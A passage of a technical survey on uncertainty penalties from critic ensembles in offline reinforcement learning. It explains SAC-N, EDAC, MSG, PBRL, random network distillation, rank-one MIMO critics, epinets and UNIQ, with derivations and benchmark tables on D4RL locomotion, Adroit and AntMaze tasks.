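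Adding critics raises the coefficient on the standard deviation equally for all actions, but it widens the gap between the penalties for familiar and unfamiliar ones. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for a recorded action and 1 for an unfamiliar one, using two critics lowers their values by about 0.06 and 0.6. Using 500 critics lowers them by about 0.3 and 3, so the gap grows from about 0.5 to 2.7.

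An and colleagues checked this with ten critics on HalfCheetah's medium dataset. They measured the penalty, which is the average estimate minus the lowest one, for actions from the behaviour policy and for uniformly random actions. The penalty was much larger for random actions throughout training, and the gap grew when they added critics. But random actions are an easy test because most of them lie far from the data. The actor searches for actions whose lowest estimate is high, and these may lie just outside the data, where the critics still agree.

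The formula also assumes that the critics are independent draws, but SAC-N trains them all on one shared target, a choice that later work questioned. Taking the minimum does not correct an error that all the critics make.

### Why Hopper needed hundreds of critics

On Hopper's medium dataset, the normalised score was 7.3 with 50 critics and 100.3 with 500, although the coefficient $c_N$ is only about a third larger with 500. The scores may differ so much partly because the penalty enters every bootstrapped target. In the earlier circuit example, the policy always finds an action that the critics overvalue by $\delta$, which leads to an error of $99\delta$ for $\gamma=0.99$. The penalty changes this error to $99(\delta-c_N\sigma)$. If $\sigma=0.4\delta$, the error is about $+10\delta$ with 50 critics and $-21\delta$ with 500, so a modest change in the coefficient can turn overestimation into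 underestimation.

An and colleagues argue that so many critics are needed because the critics agree too closely in certain directions around the recorded actions. If only the coefficient mattered, one could train ten critics and subtract three times their standard deviation.

Let $g_j=\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)$ be the gradient of critic $j$ at a recorded action $a$. It points towards the change in the action that raises the critic's estimate fastest. Assume that training has made all the critics agree at $a$ itself. Now move a small distance $k$ from $a$ in the direction of a unit vector $w$. A first-order Taylor approximation gives

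$$Q_j(s,a+kw) \approx Q(s,a) + k\,\langle w,g_j\rangle, \qquad \operatorname{Var}_j\big(Q_j(s,a+kw)\big) \approx k^2\,w^\top \operatorname{Var}(g_j)\,w.$$

Close to the data, the critics disagree about an action only if their gradients differ along the direction from the data to that action. If the gradients are nearly the same, the critics barely disagree along at least one direction, so actions in that direction receive almost no penalty.

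A two-dimensional example shows why the actor would choose such a direction. Suppose an action has components $x$ and $y$, and the gradients of three linear critics are unit vectors at angles of −10°, 0° and 10° to the $x$-axis. A step of length 1 along $x$ raises their estimates by 0.985, 1 and 0.985, so the minimum rises by 0.985. An equal step along $y$ changes the estimates by −0.17, 0 and 0.17, so the minimum falls. The critics disagree 20 times more about the step along $y$ (a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.007 along $x$), but the actor has no reason to take that step. It moves along $x$, where all three critics predict a large gain, and the penalty does not stop it if they are all wrong.

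Adding critics with gradients between −10° and 10° would not help, because the minimum along $x$ would still rise by at least 0.985. Adding a single critic with a gradient at 100° would make it fall by 0.17. If one critic in 200 differed this much from the others, an ensemble of 10 would include one about 5% of the time, and an ensemble of 500 about 92% of the time. This is one way hundreds of nearly identical critics could work when ten do not.

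Proposition 1 in the paper makes the link between alignment and low variance precise. It assumes all gradients have length 1 and the lowest cosine similarity between any two is $1-\epsilon$, so a small $\epsilon$ means they all point in nearly the same direction. Let $\bar g$ be their average and $d$ the number of action dimensions. The proof has three steps.

1. The variances of the gradients along all $d$ dimensions add up to $1-\|\bar g\|^2$.
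2. Every pair has a similarity of at least $1-\epsilon$, so $\|\bar g\|^2 \ge 1-\frac{N-1}{N}\epsilon$, and the total variance is at most $\frac{N-1}{N}\epsilon$.
3. The variance in the direction with the least disagreement, $w_{\min}$, cannot exceed the average over all $d$ dimensions.

If the critics are linear near $a$, it follows that

$$\operatorname{Var}_j\big(Q_j(s,a+kw_{\min})\big) \le \frac{1}{d}\,\frac{N-1}{N}\,k^2\epsilon.$$

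In the two-dimensional example, the lowest similarity is $\cos 20^\circ = 0.94$, so $\epsilon = 0.06$ and the bound for a step of length 1 is 0.02. The actual variance along $x$ is about 0.00005, or 400 times smaller, so the problem is worse in this case than the bound indicates.

A very small ensemble can also disagree, to first order, along only a few directions. The deviations of $N$ critics' gradients from their average sum to zero, so their covariance matrix has rank at most $N-1$. Two critics disagree along only one direction, which leaves five with no first-order disagreement in HalfCheetah's six-dimensional action space. This cannot explain why Hopper needs hundreds of critics, because its action space has three dimensions and four critics are enough for full rank.

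An and colleagues also measured alignment on Hopper's medium dataset while varying $N$, using the lowest cosine similarity between any two critics. Performance was poor when this similarity was high, as the explanation predicts. But the lowest value tends to fall as the number of pairs grows, from 45 pairs with 10 critics to 124,750 with 500, so the correlation doesn't show that alignment causes the failures. Better evidence comes from changing the alignment while keeping the number of critics fixed.

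### EDAC's diversity term

EDAC adds a term to the critics' training loss that penalises similar gradients:

$$\frac{\eta}{N-1}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\sum_{i\neq j}\langle g_i,g_j\rangle\Big],$$

where the gradients again have length 1, so each inner product is a cosine similarity. With $\eta=0$, EDAC is the same as SAC-N.

The diversity term uses only state-action pairs from the dataset, so EDAC still doesn't have to sample unfamiliar actions. At a recorded action, the Bellman loss brings the critics' values closer together while the diversity term makes their gradients point in different directions. The critics then give similar values to that action but different values to nearby ones. The gradients are taken with respect to actions, not states, because training uses only recorded states. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* explains that unfamiliar states become a problem only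 when the policy is in use.

In the two-dimensional example, if the term turns the three gradients to 0°, 120° and 240°, a step of length 1 in any direction lowers at least one critic's estimate by 0.5 or more. The minimum of the three estimates therefore has a local peak at the recorded action, so training does not push the actor away from it.

An and colleagues would ideally have maximised the variance in the direction where the critics disagree least, but backpropagating through that calculation takes a lot of compute. They maximise the total variance instead, arguing that this spreads the gradients evenly in all directions. It may not, because if half the gradients point along $+x$ and half along $-x$, the total variance is at its maximum even though the gradients do not vary along $y$. This does little harm, because when gradients of equal length average to zero, the mean estimate does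 not rise in any direction to first order, and the minimum can never exceed the mean. The actor therefore gains nothing by moving along $y$.

The total variance is also quick to compute. For unit vectors, the sum of inner products over all pairs equals $\|\sum_j g_j\|^2-N$, so the computation grows with the number of critics, not the number of pairs.

An and colleagues also tried pushing the critics' values apart by rewarding variance in the values at recorded actions in Walker2d's expert dataset. With a weight of 50, the value estimates overflowed. With a weight of 200, the standard deviation was 10.6 for recorded actions and 15.1 for random ones, and the average value estimate fell to −929. EDAC's standard deviations were 1.2 for recorded actions and 10.5 for random ones. Its policy reached a return of 5,236, while none of the three value-variance runs exceeded 511. The penalty can only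 steer the policy if it is much larger for unfamiliar actions than for recorded ones, and pushing the values apart raised it for both.

The next table gives normalised scores on Hopper for different values of $\eta$, always with 50 critics.

| Hopper dataset | η = 0 | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 25.3 | 9.3 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| medium | 7.3 | 102.2 | 101.6 | 94.5 | 75.5 |
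| expert | 2.3 | 110.3 | 110.1 | 109.8 | 109.9 |
| medium-expert | 46.9 | 103.8 | 110.7 | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| medium-replay | 100.9 | 100.3 | 101.0 | 100.2 | 20.6 |
| full-replay | 105.6 | 104.9 | 105.4 | 104.0 | 106.3 |

On the medium and expert datasets, adding a small diversity term turns near-total failure into expert-level performance with the same number of critics. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the critics' gradients matter. On the two replay datasets, which contain the varied experience a policy collected during training, SAC-N works without the term, and An and colleagues found that five critics or fewer were enough. Hopper therefore needs hundreds of critics only when the data is less varied.

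On the random dataset, every increase in $\eta$ lowers the score. The diversity term favours recorded actions regardless of their quality, and the actions in this dataset are poor. A large $\eta$ therefore brings back the weakness of policy constraints that An and colleagues set out to avoid.

### Results on the locomotion tasks

An and colleagues tested their methods on 18 datasets, six for each of the three robots. The table below averages each method's normalised scores over the robots. The CQL scores come from the researchers' own reproduction.

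| Dataset | Cloning | SAC | CQL | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 2.4 | 13.5 | 14.0 | 27.0 | 23.4 |
| medium | 56.1 | 18.6 | 62.8 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| medium-replay | 24.8 | 2.6 | 69.5 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| full-replay | 50.5 | 51.9 | 91.0 | 94.0 | 96.6 |
| medium-expert | 62.7 | 10.3 | 100.3 | 111.3 | 110.6 |
| expert | 102.7 | 0.2 | 104.4 | 107.6 | 110.7 |
| Average | 49.9 | 16.2 | 73.7 | 84.5 | 85.2 |

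SAC is SAC-N with two critics, and An and colleagues kept its other settings unchanged, so the rise from 16.2 to 84.5 comes from the extra critics alone. SAC-N's lead over CQL is largest on the medium datasets, at 22 points, and shrinks to 3 on the expert datasets. This supports the argument for uncertainty penalties, since a policy can gain the most by departing from the data when the data is mediocre. On the medium datasets, SAC-N and EDAC also chose actions at a wider range of distances from the recorded ones than CQL did.

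More critics help only if the algorithm uses them pessimistically. Another ensemble method, REM (random ensemble mixture), trains its critics on randomly weighted averages of their estimates. An and colleagues tested REM with between 2 and 1,000 critics, and its best results averaged 6.2, below plain SAC.

Extra critics don't help a method that is already pessimistic, either. When An and colleagues raised the number of critics in CQL from 2 to 100, its score fell from 61.9 to 43.7 on Hopper's medium dataset and also fell on the other two robots. This may be another reason Wu and colleagues, who combined an ensemble with a second safeguard, saw so little benefit from the ensemble.

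Among methods that penalise a dynamics model, MOReL averaged 65.1 on the same 18 datasets when An and colleagues ran it. On the 12 datasets that model-based papers usually report, SAC-N averages 76.3 and EDAC 76.0, between the 70.3 for the later reproduction of MOPO and the 80.0 for MOBILE. These figures come from different papers, so the ranking is only rough, but they largely contradict the earlier claim that ensembles are unsuited to value-based methods.

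EDAC's average lead over SAC-N, 0.7 across 18 datasets, is too small to mean much. EDAC scores higher on 10 datasets and lower on 8, and each result averages only four random seeds. On HalfCheetah's random dataset, the two methods were the same algorithm because both used ten critics and $\eta=0$, yet their scores differ by 0.4.

EDAC's clearer advantage is its smaller ensemble. For the scores in the table, SAC-N used 200 or 500 critics on Hopper, while EDAC used 50. Both methods used 10 on HalfCheetah, and on Walker2d SAC-N mostly used 20 and EDAC used 10. An and colleagues also measured computing requirements on Hopper's medium dataset, using one RTX 3090 graphics card.

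| Method | Critics | Seconds per 1,000 training steps | GPU memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 2 | 21.4 | 1.3 |
| CQL | 2 | 38.2 | 1.4 |
| SAC-N | 500 | 44.1 | 5.1 |
| EDAC | 50 | 30.8 | 1.8 |

SAC-N took only about twice as long as SAC despite having 250 times as many critics, because the critics are small networks that a graphics card can run in parallel. A full run of 3 million steps would take about 37 hours with SAC-N and 26 with EDAC. The heavy computation that Fujimoto and colleagues had expected was therefore manageable on these tasks, although it would matter more with larger networks.

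An and colleagues chose the number of critics and $\eta$ separately for many of the datasets, and they give no rule for choosing them from the data alone. A wrong choice can greatly lower the score. EDAC scored 25.3 on the random Hopper dataset, but it would have scored 6.7 with $\eta=1$, the value that works best or nearly best on the other five Hopper datasets.

### The Adroit hand

An and colleagues also tested both methods on the Adroit hand. They could not fully match CQL's original results there, so their table lists both the original scores and the ones they reproduced.

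| Dataset | Cloning | CQL (original) | CQL (reproduced) | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pen-human | 25.8 | 55.8 | 35.2 | 9.5 | 52.1 |
| pen-cloned | 38.3 | 40.3 | 27.2 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| door-human | 2.8 | 9.1 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 10.7 |
| door-cloned | 0.0 | 3.5 | 2.4 | −0.3 | 9.6 |
| hammer-human | 3.1 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| hammer-cloned | 0.7 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| relocate-human | 0.0 | 0.35 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
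| relocate-cloned | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On pen-human, which has only 5,000 transitions, SAC-N scores 9.5 with 100 critics, well below simple imitation, while EDAC scores 52.1 with 20 critics. An and colleagues suggest that the small dataset may partly explain SAC-N's failure. On pen-cloned, SAC-N scores only 4.1 points less than EDAC.

EDAC's result on pen-human also tests the theory. The hand has 24 degrees of freedom, and the gradients of 20 critics can differ in at most 19 directions. At least five directions around every recorded action therefore have no disagreement to first order, which is the situation Proposition 1 presents as dangerous. But An and colleagues set $\eta$ to 1,000 here, which should push the average gradient towards zero. The critics would then predict no gain along those directions, so training would not push the actor along them.

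Neither method learned to hammer the nail or move the ball, and all their scores on these tasks are below 1. No other method in the table does well on them either, so the failure is not specific to critic ensembles. EDAC's scores on the door datasets (10.7 ± 6.8 and 9.6 ± 8.3) vary so much between seeds that they show little more than occasional success.

The Adroit experiments also needed more adjustment than the locomotion ones. An and colleagues normalised the rewards and borrowed a change to the Bellman target from CQL. They stopped training after 200,000 steps instead of 3 million because CQL's performance declined after that point. For the pen task, the best $\eta$ was 1,000 on the human data and 10 on the cloned data. They preferred the smaller value on the cloned data because it reduced a similar decline in EDAC's performance. They did not test either method on AntMaze.

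## 2022 onwards: independent critics and cheaper substitutes for large ensembles

SAC-N and EDAC train all their critics towards one Bellman target, which uses the lowest estimate in the ensemble. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) argued that a shared pessimistic target can misstate uncertainty so badly that the penalty becomes a bonus. Their method, MSG (model standard-deviation gradients), gives each critic its own target.

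MSG did well on AntMaze with 64 separate networks, but more efficient approximations of the ensemble failed there. Most of the later work tried to make ensembles more efficient, and later ensemble methods mostly went back to shared pessimistic targets.

### Shared and separate targets

With shared targets, every critic trains towards the same pessimistic number, for example

$$y = r + \gamma\Big(\operatorname{mean}_j Q_j(s',a') - \operatorname{std}_j Q_j(s',a')\Big).$$

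SAC-N uses the minimum in place of the mean minus the standard deviation. With separate targets, critic $i$ bootstraps only from itself:

$$y_i = r + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a').$$

Each critic learns independently of the others. The algorithm applies the penalty once, when it subtracts the standard deviation of the critics' finished estimates from their mean.

Sharing can go wrong, for example, when each critic fits a straight line through two training points, with targets $y_0$ at $x=0$ and $y_1$ at $x=1$. Its estimate at $x=2$ is $2y_1-y_0$, so lowering $y_0$ raises the estimate.

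Let $y_1=1$, and let $y_0$ be 0.5 before any penalty, which gives an estimate of 1.5 at $x=2$. Suppose the next action used to compute $y_0$ is unfamiliar in some other respect, and the critics' estimates of it have a standard deviation of 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, the penalty in the shared target lowers $y_0$ by 0.9 to −0.4, and the estimate at $x=2$ rises to 2.4. All the critics have fitted the same two targets, so they agree at $x=2$ and the final penalty there is zero, which leaves the pessimistic estimate 0.9 higher than the one without a penalty.

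With separate targets, $y_0$ has a standard deviation of 0.9 across critics. The estimates at $x=2$ then have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.9, so the lower bound is 0.6.

### The argument from infinitely wide networks

Ghasemipour and colleagues prove a general version for infinitely wide neural networks. In a standard theoretical limit, the neural tangent kernel regime, such a network trains like a linear model. Let $q_i$ be the vector of critic $i$'s estimates for all the next state-action pairs that appear in targets. After critic $i$ has fitted a vector of targets $y$,

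$$q_i = C y + e_i.$$

The matrix $C$ describes how much each target affects each estimate and is the same for all critics. The vector $e_i$ depends on critic $i$'s random initial weights, averages to zero over the ensemble, and is the only source of disagreement between critics.

Bootstrapping repeats this step with new targets. If $R$ is the vector of recorded rewards and the process converges, the effects add up to a matrix $B = I+\gamma C+\gamma^2C^2+\dots$. The average estimate without any pessimism is $BCR$ in both cases, but the penalties differ:

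$$\text{separate: } \operatorname{std}_i(B e_i), \qquad \text{shared: } B\,\operatorname{std}_i(e_i).$$

With separate targets, each critic's errors propagate back through the Bellman updates with their signs intact, and the penalty is the standard deviation of the results across critics. A standard deviation cannot be negative, so this penalty never raises an estimate. With shared targets, the standard deviation is computed first and then propagated back. Because $B$ can have negative entries, such as the weight of −1 on $y_0$ in the example, the resulting penalty can be negative and raise an estimate.

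The same formulas show that sharing can also be too pessimistic. One example is a long chain in which each step's value passes straight to the step before and the critics' errors have standard deviation $\sigma$ at every step. With $\gamma=0.99$, the shared penalties add up to $100\sigma$. If the errors at different steps are independent, they partly cancel, and the separate penalty is only about $7\sigma$. This could matter in AntMaze, where the reward may be hundreds of steps away.

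To check that negative penalties can occur outside the infinite-width limit, Ghasemipour and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with linear critics. Each had 25 transitions, with 30-dimensional states and actions. After discarding runs in which bootstrapping might diverge, they found 221 with a negative penalty for at least one state-action pair. These problems have random rewards and more dimensions than transitions, so the result shows that the failure is easy to construct, but not how often it happens in practice.

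A second test used a line of states from −1 to 1, with a gap in the data in the middle, and a policy that always moves right by 0.1. With 64 small networks and separate targets, the critics disagreed about states from which the policy would have to cross the gap and agreed about states beyond it, which is the right pattern for a value estimate. Shared targets also gave a seemingly good lower bound in this example.

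When Ghasemipour and colleagues widened the networks in the way the infinite-width theorem assumes, the variances became very small and this useful pattern disappeared. A different scaling of the weights, which lets wide networks learn features from the data, preserved it. The theorem identifies a real difference between the two kinds of target, but it does not explain why finite ensembles give useful uncertainty estimates.

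Even with separate targets, the "pessimistic" lower bound can exceed the true value. It always lies below the ensemble's average, but that average can be far too high if the critics share an error.

### MSG

MSG trains $N$ critics with separate targets and trains the actor to maximise

$$\operatorname{mean}_i Q_i(s,a) - \lambda\operatorname{std}_i Q_i(s,a),$$

with $\lambda$ set to 4 or 8 in the D4RL experiments. SAC-N can raise its coefficient only by adding critics, while MSG can choose the size of the penalty and the size of the ensemble separately.

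The full MSG method also has a second safeguard, a term borrowed from CQL that favours recorded actions over the policy's own. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that this term could be necessary when the data is narrow, such as pure expert data, because an ensemble trained without bad actions cannot predict their value. They found it could also be necessary when small deviations have large consequences, as in Hopper and Walker2d. Only one of the best settings for the six AntMaze datasets omitted the term, so MSG's scores are not evidence that ensemble disagreement works on its own.

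On the locomotion tasks, MSG was competitive with CQL, and raising the number of critics from 4 to 64 made no noticeable difference. On the large AntMaze tasks, the same change raised the success rate from 46.8% to 72.6% on one dataset and from 58.2% to 71.4% on the other. The best earlier scores the paper lists for these datasets are IQL's 39.6% and 47.5%.

The most direct test of the theory was to replace MSG's independent targets with shared ones, a two-line code change. On AntMaze, both the shared minimum and the shared mean minus standard deviation failed completely, whether the ensemble had 4 critics or 64.

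The locomotion results are less clear. With 4 critics, the shared mean minus standard deviation did worse than a single critic. The shared minimum did about as well as MSG, although the paper's appendix shows it well below MSG. With 64 critics, the shared minimum got much worse on 7 of 12 datasets. Excessive pessimism may explain this drop, because a minimum over 64 critics imposes a larger penalty than a minimum over 4. Sharing does not prevent good results on locomotion, since SAC-N did well there with a shared minimum and a tuned number of critics.

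The team that proposed MSG ran all of these comparisons. They used five random seeds for MSG on AntMaze but only two for the shared-target versions, and they report the best of eight settings. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap between success and complete failure, but it could explain smaller differences.

### Three cheaper ensembles that failed on AntMaze

Ghasemipour and colleagues then tried three ensemble approximations from supervised learning whose members share most of their weights. The table gives training speed relative to a single critic with the CQL-style term.

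| Ensemble | What the members share | Speed with 4 | Speed with 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | nothing | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Multi-head | everything except the last layer | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| MIMO | everything except the first and last layers | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Batch Ensembles | weight matrices, which each member rescales | 0.72 | 0.29 |

MIMO stands for multi-input multi-output. It joins several copies of the input, passes them through one network and splits the output into several predictions.

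A multi-head ensemble of 64 is eight times faster than 64 separate networks, so a good substitute would have been useful. Batch Ensembles with 4 members performed well on the locomotion tasks and did best of the three approximations. On AntMaze, all three were very unreliable and failed for most settings, with either 4 or 64 members.

One possible reason is that ensemble members that share weights also share errors, so they disagree too little where it matters. The experiments did not test this explanation, but they show that an ensemble that uses less compute can seem adequate on locomotion and fail on a harder task. This is important because most later substitutes have been tested mainly on locomotion.

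### PBRL: training on unfamiliar actions

PBRL (pessimistic bootstrapping) also appeared in 2022, in Bai, Wang and colleagues' *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It subtracts a multiple of the critics' standard deviation from the next action's value in every Bellman target. Its main addition is to train the critics directly on out-of-distribution (OOD) actions.

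They thought this necessary because a Bellman update changes the critic only at recorded state-action pairs. A penalty in the target lowers the value that passes back to earlier states, but it leaves the critics' estimates for the unfamiliar action itself uncorrected. PBRL therefore samples actions from the current policy in recorded states and gives each critic the target

$$Q_i(s,a) - \beta_{\text{ood}}\operatorname{std}_j Q_j(s,a).$$

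In the cart example, the three critics' values for going fast at B were 3, 1.5 and 0.4, with a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 1.07. With a coefficient of 1, PBRL subtracts the full standard deviation from each, giving new targets of 1.93, 0.43 and −0.67. Their mean is about 0.6, so going slow, which has a value of 1, becomes the better choice. CQL would also lower the value of going fast, but by an amount that does not depend on whether the critics agree. When the critics agree, PBRL leaves the value almost unchanged, even if they are wrong.

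The size of the correction is also hard to set. If the critics stored a separate value for each action, every update would lower all three estimates by 1.07 without changing their disagreement, so the next update would lower them again. In a neural network, fitting the recorded data counteracts this, and Bai and colleagues also reduce the coefficient during training.

*Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* supports PBRL's design with a proof that, in linear MDPs, ensemble disagreement combined with OOD sampling gives a valid uncertainty quantifier in the sense of Jin and colleagues. The proof does not extend to the deep networks that PBRL uses.

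*Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Luu and colleagues, 2024) lists PBRL at an average of 74.4 on 15 locomotion datasets. The scores An and colleagues published for the same datasets average 82.5 for SAC-N and 82.9 for EDAC. Good locomotion scores are therefore possible without OOD sampling. The comparison does not show that OOD sampling is harmful, because PBRL uses only ten critics and the other two methods often use more.

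OOD sampling is also slow. Nguyen and colleagues measured 103 seconds per 1,000 training steps for PBRL on Hopper's medium dataset, compared with 32 seconds for CQL.

### Larger batches instead of more critics

Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2022) then aimed to shorten the long training times of critic ensembles in *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL*. Their method, LB-SAC (large-batch SAC), keeps SAC-N's algorithm but uses far more transitions in each gradient step and raises the learning rate to match.

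They report that this penalises OOD actions more strongly, so a smaller ensemble is enough, and that it makes training three to four times faster on average. The extra disagreement replaces EDAC's diversity term. The evidence comes from the team's own experiments.

LB-SAC's speedup depends on hardware that can process a large batch almost as quickly as a small one. The method also keeps the shared minimum, so it does not address Ghasemipour and colleagues' objection.

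### Random network distillation and the dispute over it

Random network distillation (RND) does without an ensemble. It starts with a network $\bar f$ whose random weights never change, and trains a second network $f$ to reproduce its output on the recorded state-action pairs. The penalty is the prediction error,

$$b(s,a)=\big\|f(s,a)-\bar f(s,a)\big\|^2.$$

The error should be small on pairs that $f$ was trained on and larger elsewhere. Researchers first used it in online learning, as a bonus that encourages an agent to explore. Offline methods instead subtract it as a penalty.

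Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-exploration* and concluded that RND did not separate recorded actions from OOD ones well enough. They instead used the prediction error of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct recorded actions.

Nikulin and colleagues disagreed in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023), which introduced SAC-RND. They argued that RND discriminates well enough, but that a simple way of feeding the state and action into the random network produces a penalty the actor cannot minimise. They changed the network so that one input rescales and shifts the features computed from the other, a technique called feature-wise linear modulation. They report that, with this change, SAC-RND performs comparably to ensemble methods on D4RL and much better than earlier methods without ensembles.

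An extreme case shows why the two explanations differ. A penalty of 0 on every recorded action and 1 on every other action separates the two groups perfectly. But the penalty is constant away from the data, so its gradient there is zero and can't guide the actor back toward recorded actions. A test that only compares the penalty on recorded and random actions would miss this problem.

The 2023 result shows that RND's success depends on a detail of the architecture and that the earlier failure was not inherent to RND. RND measures how unfamiliar an action is but does not account for the action's effect on the return. Two equally unfamiliar actions get similar penalties even if the value of only one is easy to predict.

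### The rank-one MIMO critic

Nguyen and colleagues object that ensembles of separate critics use too much computation and memory. Their substitute, which appeared in a journal in 2024 and as a preprint in February 2026, keeps one weight matrix $W$ per layer and gives member $k$ two vectors, $v_k$ and $s_k$. The member's own weights are

$$W_k = W\circ(v_k s_k^\top),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 shared weights, and each member adds only 512. Ten members therefore need about 71,000 weights in that layer, while ten separate networks need 655,000. Each member's vectors start as random patterns of +1 and −1, to make the members differ.

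This is the same construction as Batch Ensembles, the approximation that failed on AntMaze when used with MSG. Nguyen and colleagues combine it with a shared minimum target, as in SAC-N. They tested it only on the locomotion tasks, so their results do not contradict that failure.

On 15 datasets, the method averaged 83.6. The paper emphasises leads of 9 points over PBRL and 12 over EDAC-10, a version of EDAC with ten critics. Full-sized EDAC averages 82.9 on the same datasets, so it is more accurate to say that the method matches the large ensembles with less computation. Training on Hopper's medium dataset took 17.8 seconds per 1,000 steps and 0.97 GB of memory, compared with 103 seconds and 1.8 GB for PBRL. Part of the saving comes from updating the actor only every second step and doing no OOD sampling, rather than from the architecture.

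The method is also very sensitive to the number of members. The next table shows results on Walker2d's medium-expert dataset.

| Members | Score | Average value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 300 billion |
| 5 | 92.9 | 410 |
| 10 | 112.8 | 373 |
| 15 | 23 | −5 million |
| 20 | 0.4 | −2 trillion |

By the usual approximation, increasing the ensemble from 10 members to 15 raises the penalty coefficient by only about 12%, from 1.56 to 1.75. But the value estimate collapses, probably because bootstrapping amplifies the change, as may have happened with SAC-N on Hopper. Nguyen and colleagues chose the number of members for each dataset by random search between 2 and 20, and they give no way to find it from the data alone.

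They also reward the actor for assigning high probability to recorded actions. Without this term, they found training on Walker2d's expert dataset very unstable. As with MSG, the disagreement penalty had to be combined with a constraint when the data was narrow.

### Uncertainty sets and epinets

Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that SAC-N takes the lowest estimate for each action separately, which ignores how the critics' estimates for different actions vary together.

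Taking the minimum across critics separately for each action can give a policy a lower value than any of the critics would. Suppose one critic assigns two actions values of 1 and 0, and another assigns them 0 and 1. The minimum for each action is 0, so a policy that picks each action half the time appears to be worth 0, even though its value is 0.5 under both critics.

Their method, ERSAC (epistemic robust soft actor-critic), replaces the separate minimums with a set of plausible value vectors and evaluates the policy at the worst vector in the set. SAC-N corresponds to a box that covers every combination of values between the lowest and highest estimates. A tighter alternative is an ellipsoid fitted to the estimates. If $\mu$ is the vector of average values, $\Sigma$ their covariance across the ensemble, and $\pi$ the vector of action probabilities, the worst case is

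$$\pi^\top\mu - \Upsilon\sqrt{\pi^\top\Sigma\,\pi},$$

where $\Upsilon$ sets the size of the ellipsoid. This is a lower confidence bound on the value of the whole policy in that state. In the example, the two critics' errors cancel and the result is 0.5.

An epinet can then replace the ensemble. It is a small addition to a single network and takes a random vector $z$ as an extra input, so each draw of $z$ gives a different set of values. One part of the epinet is a fixed random network, which keeps the draws different where data is scarce, and another part learns from the data. Chenreddy and Delage make the output linear in $z$, which gives $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ directly without sampling.

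Shared targets are a problem here too, because the best fit to a single target would make all the draws identical and remove the uncertainty. To prevent this, training adds $z$-dependent noise to the target and uses regularisation.

Chenreddy and Delage also criticise ensembles for mixing epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. This criticism applies more to MOPO, which penalises predicted noise, than to SAC-N, whose critics each estimate only an average return.

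In this table, a score of 100 equals the return of a reference policy, and each score is an average over data from three behaviour policies that differ in how much risk they take.

| Task | Transitions | SAC-N | Ellipsoid, ensemble | Ellipsoid, epinet | Behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1,000 | 76 | 79 | 77 | 90 |
| CartPole | 10,000 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 | 69 | 97 | 97 | 89 |
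| LunarLander | 10,000 | 93 | 101 | 102 | 89 |
| LunarLander | 100,000 | 98 | 104 | 106 | 89 |

The largest gain, 28 points on the smallest LunarLander dataset, was the same with an ensemble as with an epinet, so it comes from the shape of the set. The epinet's contribution is to reach similar scores with less computation. On the smallest CartPole dataset, all the methods did worse than the policy that collected the data.

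Chenreddy and Delage also report that the epinet version ranked among the top three methods on all five Atari games they tried. They designed the CartPole and LunarLander datasets themselves. ERSAC, as they define it, requires discrete actions, so it has no scores on D4RL's robot tasks to compare with SAC-N's or EDAC's.

### UNIQ's conformal rescaling

*UNIQ* targets a different defect: the same amount of disagreement can mean high uncertainty in one task and low uncertainty in another. It builds on IQL (implicit Q-learning), which avoids OOD actions by learning a state's value only from recorded actions. IQL estimates an expectile of those actions' values, a generalised average controlled by a number $\tau$. The expectile equals the mean at $\tau=0.5$ and approaches the highest value as $\tau$ approaches 1.

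IQL uses the same expectile $\tau$ in every state. UNIQ lowers $\tau$ in states where a small ensemble of value estimates disagrees, and subtracts $\kappa$ times the disagreement from the Bellman target. The ensemble has three members at each of three expectile levels, with shared low-rank parts to save memory.

To put disagreement on a common scale, UNIQ sets aside 20% of the data and measures how far the current values are from satisfying the Bellman equation on each held-out transition. It takes a high quantile $\hat q$ of these errors and computes

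$$u(s)=\frac{\operatorname{std}_k V_k(s)}{\hat q}.$$

This step borrows from conformal prediction, which constructs error bounds that hold with a chosen probability without assuming the shape of the distribution. The guarantee covers the Bellman error on a new transition from the same data, but not the error in the value of a particular state. The paper itself describes the step as a global rescaling. For example, if $\hat q=2$, disagreements of 1 and 3 become 0.5 and 1.5 and keep their order.

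On nine locomotion datasets, UNIQ averaged 85.2 over three seeds, compared with 81.6 for IQL and 92.9 for EDAC. Its reported tenfold memory saving over EDAC compares a measured 250 MB for UNIQ with an estimated 2,500 MB for EDAC. The paper also estimates 700 MB for SAC-N, but An and colleagues measured higher memory use for SAC-N than for EDAC on Hopper, so the size of the saving is doubtful.

The ablations also leave it unclear whether adapting to uncertainty helps. On four datasets with one seed, the full method averaged 59.4, and a version with a single ensemble member averaged 59.1. A single member gives no disagreement to measure, so $u(s)$ is zero in every state and there is no uncertainty signal to adapt to. Removing the conformal rescaling lowered the average to 45.2, mostly because of Hopper medium-replay. But the full method uses $\kappa=0$ on that dataset, which switches off the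 deduction from the target. It uses $\kappa=0.5$ on the other three.

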